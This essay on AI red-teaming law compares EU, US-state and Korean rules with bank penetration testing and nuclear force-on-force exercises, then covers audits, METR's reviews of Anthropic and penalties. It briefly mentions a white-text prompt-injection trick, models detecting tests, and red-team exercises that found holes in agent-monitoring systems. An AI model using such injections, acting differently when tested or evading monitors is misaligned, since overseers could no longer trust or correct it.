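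Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks. The article sets no minimum number of hours and does not specify who should do the testing. Recital 114 adds that evaluation should take place particularly before a model first reaches the market, and that testing may be internal or independent, as appropriate, so a developer can comply using only its own staff.

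Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, and those that don't must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

Signatories write a safety framework, run lighter tests at points they choose during development, and carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They identify the systemic risks, analyse each one, and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and start again. Even the EU's regime leaves much of the standard to the developer, which sets its own criteria for "acceptable" but has to justify them.

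The Code goes further than Article 55 on outside testers. It requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. A company is exempt if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Few people can test whether a model could help with biological weapons, so a developer that starts looking shortly before release might easily qualify for the second exemption.

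The evaluators need enough access to find problems. An outsider who sees only the finished product may see it refuse a dangerous question but not learn whether it could have answered. The institute's summary mentions access to the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning, and the versions with the fewest safeguards, but the Code gives these only as examples. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining what this means in practice, and that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time.

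The EU's high-risk rules, which would cover the plumber's credit model, do not mention red-teaming. Providers will have to test a system before they sell it, against measures and thresholds they have defined in advance. They will also have to make it resistant to outsiders who try to change its output by exploiting its weaknesses, as with the white-text trick. This comes close to a red-teaming duty, because a provider probably could not show that its system resists attacks without attacking it. But the rules specify only the result and let the provider decide how to demonstrate it.

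The three American states take another approach. A large frontier developer in California must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. They include:

- deciding which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has them,
- applying safeguards based on those assessments,
- reviewing both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and
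- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.

When it releases a model, the developer must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. This does not require anyone to attack the model or any outside evaluator to take part, so a developer could apparently comply by reporting that none did. An analysis by the California State Assembly described the bill as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, and as much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

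New York's RAISE Act was stricter at first. The version that became law in December 2025 required developers to describe their testing procedure in detail, including whether someone could misuse or modify the model, run it with more computing power, or combine it with other software to make it more dangerous. It also banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning roughly a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits both the ban and the requirement to describe testing. It follows California's ten subjects almost word for word, though developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each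 one.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act and can consider further reporting requirements. It could perhaps require developers to publish more about the red-teaming they do, but its power to require red-teaming is much more doubtful.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also uses California's list. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Developers will have to supply the summaries of their assessments in machine-readable form, so that others can check claims about models more easily. The act adds an annual outside audit, but an auditor could still report full compliance if the developer followed an undemanding framework.

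South Korea's act sets out more of its requirements in the law itself. Developers of very large models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. Firms that supply or use high-impact AI must have a risk management plan and a person to supervise the system. The act does not mention adversarial testing for either group.

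M-25-21 requires testing before deployment, and the tests must reflect the results the agency expects in real use. If a vendor keeps its code secret, the agency can test the system by sending it queries and examining the answers. The requirement makes sense for finding ordinary errors, such as a benefits system misreading foreign dates. It would not necessarily lead anyone to look for white text on an invoice, because ordinary applicants do not put it there.

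### The federal orders of 2023 and 2026

For a little over a year, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required private developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their red-team tests to the US government. It did not directly require the tests, so a developer that had run few of them had little to report. The order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that Illinois has now copied this threshold.

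President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty had been a small part of a long order that also covered privacy, discrimination and lost jobs, according to AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) still has voluntary agreements with major developers to test their models before release, mainly for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describe the arrangement as a product of the Biden years. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all submitted models by June 2026.

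The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives voluntary testing a more formal structure. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to design a framework that developers can choose to join. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". A participating developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

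The Miami Herald reported that the administration had considered mandatory reviews and dropped the idea. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. In a statement quoted by PBS, the White House said that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

The order is unusual because it selects models by measured capability, which should include a small model that is very good at hacking and exclude a large one that isn't. But the benchmark is classified, so developers have to ask the government whether a model meets it, whereas they can check a compute threshold themselves before training. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach but told PBS he worried that the order is vague about how models are chosen. The benchmark also tests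 only cyberattack capability, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not be "covered", although CAISI could still test it under the separate agreements.

### Naming the method or leaving it to the developer

The argument for naming adversarial testing in a law is that developers then can't leave it out. Under Article 55, a company with no record of adversarial testing is in breach, and a regulator can see that without technical expertise. Under SB 53, the same company is in breach only if it committed to the testing in its own framework or made a misleading statement about what it had done.

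Frameworks also give developers a reason to promise less, because the law penalizes them for breaking their promises. Suppose one developer promises 500 hours of outside red-teaming before each release and another promises "appropriate testing". The first breaks the law if it completes only 450 hours, while the second could probably defend doing 50. A lawyer might well advise the first developer to remove the number from its framework, which the law allows if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

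Frameworks still have advantages. The largest developers wrote them before any law required it, and California's legislators wanted to make that practice consistent and hold companies to it. Because the documents are public, customers, journalists and rival companies can compare them, and a developer whose promises are much weaker than everyone else's may have to explain why. A framework can also include tests that no legislature would have thought of. When a statute prescribes a particular test, companies may stop testing once they pass it.

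Red-teaming methods go out of date. Someone who wrote a red-teaming duty in 2023 would probably have pictured people typing trick questions into a chatbot. That duty might have missed indirect prompt injection, and it would have done little about models that recognise when they are being tested. It would also have left out OpenAI's replays of real conversations, which aren't attacks.

Article 55 largely avoids this trap because it ties testing to the state of the art and leaves the detail to a code that the EU can revise without amending the Act. The EU then has to keep the code current. The experts who led its drafting recommended reviewing it regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. Their statement, from July 2025, gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus as examples of the most advanced models. Both are now several generations old, so two years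 between reviews looks too long.

Texas rewards red-teaming but does not require it. Under an AI law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming, can use that as a defence. This reduces companies' fear that testing will only produce evidence against them. It does little to make a reluctant company test, particularly since the law prohibits only a fairly short list of deliberate misuses.

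New York's discarded text may contain the best compromise. Developers would have had to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and keep the records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. They could have chosen any method, but anyone who read the records would have been able to recognize a weak test. The text gave the attorney general access to the developer's safety protocol on request but did not expressly include the test records. This gap would have been easy to fix, and regulators could have read the most dangerous details in confidence.

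A law for high-impact systems could combine this with the EU's approach. It would require an adversarial test aimed at specified harms, leave the technique to a code that experts update often, and make the developer or deployer keep a record that would let someone else repeat the test. The bank's red-team report came close to such a record. Because the code would cover techniques, the law would not need to mention white text, which nobody at the bank had thought of before January.

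## Compulsory attack tests in banking and nuclear power

The European Union already requires its most important banks to hire people to try to break into their computers, and the United States requires nuclear power plants to defend against mock armed attacks. Lawmakers in both cases had to settle questions that a red-teaming law for AI would also raise, including who chooses the target and what happens if an attack succeeds.

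### Attacking a European bank

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers the computer security of financial firms. Article 26, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (European Union, 2022), requires selected firms to undergo "threat-led penetration testing" at least every three years, though regulators can change the interval for a particular firm. An ordinary penetration test looks for technical weaknesses, often in a single system. A threat-led test imitates a particular kind of attacker targeting the whole firm, including its staff, and runs on the live systems that customers use.

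The authority decides which firms to test. The technical standards in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) give it a starting list, which includes systemically important banks, clearing houses, the largest trading venues and insurers, and payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. The authority can excuse a listed firm whose risks don't justify a test, and it can add others. It has good reason to be selective, because the tests are "very resource-intensive", according to *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA.

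The firm proposes what to attack. In a written document, it lists all its critical or important functions, such as payments, and explains why it has included or left out each one. Both its board and the authority must approve the document before the test can go ahead. A bank that wanted to keep its weakest department out of the test would therefore have to justify the omission.

Very few people at the firm know about the test. A small control team manages it, and the staff who defend the firm's systems, called the blue team, normally learn of it only after the attack is over. If they knew in advance, they would probably be more alert than usual.

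The firm must always use an outside threat-intelligence provider, which typically spends about four weeks studying the firm as a criminal would, looking for leaked passwords, web addresses that people could mistake for the firm's own, and revealing posts by employees. The provider then proposes attacks modelled on the criminals or hostile states likely to target the firm, and the head of the control team picks at least three. The authority must approve the intelligence report and then the red team's plan.

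The red team attacks for at least 12 weeks and reports its progress weekly. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that the test still shows what an intruder could do next. The final report must mention any leg-up.

Outside red teams need a manager with at least five years' experience of this kind of testing, at least two other members with two years each, five references, and insurance. Under the European Union's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 27*, they must also hold a certificate from an accreditation body or follow a formal code of conduct. A firm can use its own staff if the authority agrees, but it must hire outsiders for every third test. A team that includes any of the firm's own staff counts as internal. The biggest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, can use only outsiders.

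### After the attack

Within ten weeks after the attack ends, the red team and the defenders replay it together and compare what the attackers did with what the defenders noticed. They also explore weaknesses that the attackers had no time to test. Once the authority confirms that both teams' reports are complete, the firm has eight weeks to submit a summary and a remediation plan. For every finding, the plan must give the root cause, the proposed fix, the expected completion date, the staff responsible and the risk of doing nothing.

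The authority then issues an attestation, which certifies only that the firm carried out the test according to the rules. A bank whose testers reached all their targets can still get one if it reported this and agreed a repair plan. This is sensible, because a bank that needed a clean result would have a reason to look for weak testers. But the authority issues the attestation without waiting for the repairs, so the bank's supervisors still have to check that they are made.

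British regulators have run a similar programme, CBEST, since 2014, and they publish its general findings. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests and counts 469 successful tactics. Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as unpatched systems, weak passwords, employees keeping passwords in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that barely checked who was calling.

The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023) had also stressed basic cyber hygiene, and used the word "again". Repeating this advice after a decade of testing is a little discouraging, but it doesn't prove that any particular firm ignored its results, because the reports combine findings from many firms without naming them. The Bank warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place. It wants firms to check that a repair has reduced the risk, and encourages them to change testers between tests.

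The firms also assessed their own handling of threat intelligence and, on the whole, scored themselves above target in all four areas. These scores don't contradict the test results, because a firm can have good intelligence and weak defences. But a regulator who saw only the self-assessments would have known little about the spreadsheets.

### Attacking an American nuclear plant

The U.S. Code's *Security evaluations* requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to evaluate, at least once every three years, the security forces at the nuclear sites it selects. The evaluations must include "force-on-force" exercises, in which mock attackers try to sabotage the plant. According to ANS's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the NRC has held these exercises since 1991, but each plant faced one only about every eight years before the September 2001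 attacks.

The attackers imitate the "design basis threat", an official description of the enemy that every plant must be able to defend against, including its equipment and tactics. In 2025, NRC inspectors spent a week studying a plant's defences, then wrote attack scenarios with advice from US special forces. Two weeks later, the attackers and the guards fought a mock battle with laser gear and blanks while a second team of guards protected the plant.

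The attackers come from the industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, manages one of the two teams, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage the other. Congress told the NRC to limit conflicts of interest. An NRC background paper lists three safeguards: an independent attacking team watched by NRC inspectors and military advisers, standard laser gear that the NRC supplies, and scenarios that the NRC writes.

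A plant fails if the attackers simulate destroying or disabling everything in the chosen "target set". This is a minimum combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably lead to serious damage to the reactor core or the spent fuel. If the guards stop the attackers after they have destroyed only part of the set, the result is "marginal". The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* records 33 exercises in 2025. The defenders won 30, one was marginal and two were failures. There were eight failures from 2018 to 2025, with no more than two in any year.

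A plant that fails must correct the weakness and, where appropriate, take temporary measures until it does. All eight failures received a "green" finding, the grade for very low security significance, which brings no further regulatory action once the plant has fixed the problem. That grade is odd for an exercise that would have ended with a damaged reactor.

The public report does not name the plants that failed, because the details would help a real attacker. Two congressional committees receive those details in a separate version.

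In the background paper, NRC staff report that the exercises still reveal weaknesses that aren't apparent from a plant's security plans, even after many earlier inspections and exercises.

### The NRC steps back

In May 2025 a presidential order told the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry, and two months later the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to stop running force-on-force exercises. In February 2026 the NRC's executive director for operations proposed a milder reform in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026). Losing an exercise would no longer automatically count as a finding. The NRC would also drop the labels "effective" and "ineffective" because they had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. Plants could write their own scenarios using targets and attack routes chosen by the NRC, which would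 have to approve each scenario.

Safford's *Staff Requirements* (2026) recorded on 2 April that the commissioners had agreed to recast the outcomes as lessons and to give plants a larger role in writing scenarios. They also went further than King by deciding that, after the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will stop running exercises and will watch a single one run by the plant. King had wanted two exercises per inspection, partly because one may end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack.

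None of the three safeguards against conflicts of interest applies when a plant runs its own exercise. The statute still requires the NRC to limit such conflicts, so the agency will need new safeguards. Its staff have until June 2028 to present a plan. King noted that the report to Congress would need a new format once the NRC no longer decided who had won, so the public will probably also lose the yearly count of failures.

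In June the agency also proposed replacing many detailed security rules with performance-based ones. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates that this would save the industry and the agency between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that plant owners could "dramatically weaken" their defences. The rule was apparently still a proposal on 28 October, when gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the presidential order.

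The two reforms fit together badly because a regulator that stops prescribing fences and cameras, and judges only whether the defence works, depends more on realistic tests.

### What makes the duties enforceable

| | EU finance under DORA | US nuclear plants, up to 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the target | The firm proposes it and the authority approves it | The NRC |
| Who attacks | Qualified testers, from outside at least every third time | An industry team that the NRC oversees |
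| Who sees the results | The firm and the authority | The plant, the NRC and two congressional committees |
| What follows | A repair plan for every finding | Correction of weaknesses, which inspectors can check |

An authority controls the target, so a firm can't satisfy the duty by attacking something it knows is strong. The authority also gets involved before the test, when it can still improve a weak plan. Under DORA, it can stop a firm from hiring testers who don't meet the standard.

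The results can be specific because they are confidential. A bank that had to publish its findings would have good reason to describe them vaguely, since criminals would read them too. The regulator needs the details to judge the repairs, and the duty to repair is what makes the test useful. The CBEST findings suggest that repair is also the hardest part to get right.

A full force-on-force inspection under the existing programme takes 393 hours of inspection work, according to King's paper. Colorado's legislature budgeted 0.4 of a staff post for its entire AI act, which would cover about two such inspections a year.

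### Where AI differs

A nuclear plant has a few disasters to prevent and a bank can list its critical functions, but a general-purpose model has too many uses to list. DORA partly addresses this through pooled testing, which lets several financial firms that depend on one technology supplier share a test of it if separate arrangements might harm the supplier's other customers. Banks that use the same document reader could share a test of its language model, though each would still have to test its own product.

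DORA's tests may already cover some AI systems, because the red team can attack the technology behind any critical function in the test's scope. At a European bank, the team could try the white-text trick. But the test would miss faults that involve no attacker, such as the credit model's treatment of plumbers.

AI also has no agreed pass mark. Under the nuclear rule, one successful attack counts as a failure, and every system that the UK's AI Security Institute has tested would fail by that standard. A law can work without a pass mark, as DORA does, by requiring a proper test and then repairs. This works less well for AI. A bank can delete a spreadsheet of passwords, but a developer often can't remove a model's weakness completely, so someone has to decide how much remaining weakness is acceptable.

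A regulator could make that decision easier by borrowing the idea of a design basis threat. For the document reader, the regulator might specify a fraudster with a word processor, no inside help and 300 attempts. The bank would then know whom it had to keep out and could measure how often such a person succeeds.

Finding testers would be harder for AI than for banking. Someone who has specialised in attacking chatbots since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 has about four years' experience, one year less than DORA requires of a red team's manager. DORA allows a firm to hire less qualified people in exceptional circumstances, but the firm must reduce the resulting risks, record how it did so and satisfy the authority. This seems better than excusing the developer, as the EU's code for general-purpose AI does, because outsiders still carry out a test.

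Tests of AI models are also harder to keep secret. A bank can run a test without telling its security staff, but an AI model may detect a test from the task it is given.

The biggest difference is probably speed. Under DORA, a firm has up to six months to submit the scope of its test. Intelligence then takes four weeks, the attack 12, the joint review ten and the repair plan eight, so the whole process can take about 60 weeks, not counting the authority's approvals. The software firm updates the bank's document reader every few months, so the repair plan could describe a version no longer in use.

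A fixed three-year cycle suits a nuclear plant whose physical layout rarely changes. For AI, the law would need to tie testing to changes in the system, perhaps with a short retest after each significant update and a full exercise less often. Connecting an unchanged model to a new tool would also have to count as a significant update.

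## Checking and enforcing a duty to test

Suppose a law required the bank to have its document reader attacked again after every significant update. In June the software firm sends a new version, the testers are busy with another product, and nobody runs the retest. The law has no effect unless someone outside the bank can find this out and act on it.

The duty first has to be specific enough that it is clear when the bank has broken it. If the bank has promised only "appropriate testing", it can argue that this update needed none. Someone then has to check, because even a huge fine won't deter the bank if no one looks at the test records. That person needs access to the records and, if they look odd, to the reader itself. Finally, the penalty has to cost the bank more than the retest would have, or even a thorough inspection will achieve little.

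### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. A company that becomes "large" later has 90 days to comply. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation in which the industry had heavy influence, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026).

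The audit covers only one section of the act that the Illinois General Assembly passed. That section contains the duties to publish and follow a safety framework, to publish a report with each new model, to send summaries of internal-use risks to the state, and to avoid misleading statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state is in another section, so the auditor does not have to check it.

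Auditors will mostly compare what the developer did with what its framework promised. If the framework promises 500 hours of outside red-teaming, the auditor can ask for the timesheets. But NYU Stern quotes a typical line from an existing framework, "we may also solicit external expert input", which a developer can honour without doing anything.

The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is good enough or whether the model is dangerous. Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the audit as premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. NYU Stern replies that the audit is limited enough to carry out without settled safety standards, and that auditors have until 2028 to prepare.

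The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has named senior people to carry out the framework and given them the power to do so. The auditor could check that power by asking them when they last delayed a launch.

The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. The act does not expressly entitle the auditor to run the model. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These are sensible precautions against theft, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to write a detailed report.

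Within 30 days of receiving that report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer itself decides what to remove and how much to explain. It can remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

State officials get the redacted copy too. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report, although the developer must keep it while it deploys the model and for five years afterward. The act exempts unredacted reports in officials' hands from freedom of information requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes. The attorney general could probably demand the full report as evidence in a lawsuit,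 but he would first need grounds to sue, and the developer might have redacted the information that would provide them.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

No one has yet carried out an Illinois audit. The closest public examples of outside checking are the reviews of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic agreed to them voluntarily.

The first of the autumn's reviews, published on 20 October 2026, concerned the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report on its own models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less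 credit to the safeguards or the models' training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic's comments led to minor changes but altered none of their conclusions.

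METR had much better access for its next project, which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, and held about 15 interviews, between 12 August and 29 October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that they neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests.

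They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times the old rate would not have surprised them. They also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase.

Readers can't do much to check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help competitors move faster. METR had kept the right to reveal when a redaction mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This disclosure is better than silent editing, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as the assessment says in a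 passage quoted by Brinsa.

The same access exposed a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it believed. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up from AI was significant but had not yet reached "a factor of 2". In a confidential version, it put its central estimate just below two and admitted that the true figure might plausibly be higher, Brinsa reports. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

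Five days after METR published this review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had relied on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Outsiders cannot tell whether METR's review influenced the timing.

The redactions soon became a political problem. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report in late November. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied that day, in a letter with the same title, that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material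 but does not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne has the stronger argument, at least in principle. The regulators who oversee attack tests on European banks read the findings in confidence, and two congressional committees do the same for American nuclear plants. An Illinois auditor will be able to see everything relevant, but unless the law changes, the state officials who are supposed to act on the audit may be in much the same position as Byrne.

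METR has also checked companies by attacking their systems. In March it described how one employee had spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. In October it described a similar exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. An auditor who only compared a company's documents with its promises would probably have missed them.

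### Who picks and pays the checker

In Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The act forbids either company to have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the payment depend on the result. The auditor must list any conflicts of interest among its staff, and a named lead auditor must sign. But an audit firm that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient, and the act doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same firm.

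Good evidence about this problem comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). These auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings repeated. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The results might be weaker for AI, because a judgment about a safety framework is harder to repeat than a measurement at a chimney. Assigning auditors and paying them centrally would still be easy to copy. Illinois already charges large frontier developers for the cost of running its act,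 and could collect the auditors' fees in the same way.

METR avoids one of these conflicts because Anthropic doesn't pay it, though it gets free use of Anthropic's models for the work. METR relies on donors, and it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. It also announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The team has six members and works in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require some redactions.

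Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

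The point about authority is the strongest. METR's autumn reviews were awkward for Anthropic in several places, which is some evidence that friendship did not make them more lenient. But Anthropic could end the arrangement after a review it disliked more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

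The EU comes closer to that approach. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or choose independent experts to do it, and can fine a developer that refuses access.

Another proposal is to license auditors. According to DLA Piper, a US discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and oversee "independent verification organizations", which large frontier developers would then hire. Virginia has passed a law requiring officials to study whether such a system would work. Licensing would let the government remove an auditor that passes everyone, and would stop developers from hiring unqualified friends as auditors.

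It would also give whoever issues the licences a lot of power over a very small profession. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. A hostile official could use those ties to exclude many of the people who know how to do the work.

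It is also unclear what an applicant for certification as an auditor would have to know. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is ahead of the science, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. She wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can develop such methods. For now, it may be wiser for the state to disqualify bad auditors than to certify good ones, because officials can recognise a missing test or an undisclosed conflict of interest without first settling how to measure the risk of losing control of AI.

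### What a violation costs

Illinois can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. New York has the same limits, and California's limit is $1 million. Illinois can impose the fine if a developer skips the audit, breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or fails to report an incident. If the developer of a general-purpose model intentionally or negligently breaks the EU's rules, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

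For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalties compare as follows.

| Penalty | Maximum | Share of annual revenue | Time the developer needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First violation in California, New York or Illinois | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| Later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 0.006% | 32 minutes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |

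If a required test would delay a new model by a week, and the model will raise this developer's revenue by 5 per cent, skipping the test brings in about $48 million. Even if Illinois were certain to detect every violation and impose the maximum penalty, it would have to prove 17 separate violations before the penalties exceeded that sum. At the EU's maximum, the expected fine outweighs the extra revenue once the developer thinks it has a 3.2 per cent chance of being fined. Some of the revenue would go on costs, so the developer would gain less by skipping the test, but the difference between the two systems would still be very large.

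The state penalties could have been larger. When New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the limits were $10 million and $30 million. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have tied the most serious penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Those penalties would have grown with the model and could have been substantial even for a developer with expensive hardware but few customers.

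A small fine can still matter if other consequences follow it. An official finding that a company broke its own safety promises would interest customers, investors and newspapers. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and private lawsuits. It suggests that developers review the role of legal privilege, which lets a company keep some communications with its lawyers out of court. A developer that took this advice too far would be hiding its auditor's findings from the court. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois bill, so they presumably expect its effects on them to be tolerable.

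### Who can bring a case

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that only the attorney general can sue for the Illinois penalties. Private citizens can't sue over a violation of the act, but it doesn't affect their other claims, so a victim could still bring an ordinary damages suit. An auditor who finds a serious breach can describe it in the audit report but can't sue over it.

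The attorney general therefore depends on other people to notice violations, and employees are likely to know first. Illinois forbids developers from punishing staff whose work covers critical safety risks for reporting a violation of the act to the authorities. It also requires large developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous complaints and to update the person who complained every month. California has similar protections, but DLA Piper notes that New York's act does not include them.

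An early dispute in California shows how hard it can be for outsiders to establish a violation. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability "high". The group argued that, under OpenAI's published framework, this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had not applied them.

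OpenAI denied the allegation and said it was confident it had complied with the law. It read its framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model also has long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone on long tasks). Its tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and the allegation remains unproven.

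OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the tests and interpreted both. It may well have been right about what its framework meant, but a developer that drafts its own rules benefits from every ambiguity in them, unless a court interprets unclear promises against the company that made them. An annual audit would help a little, because the auditor would have to take a signed position on the disputed sentence.

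### Powers to stop a model

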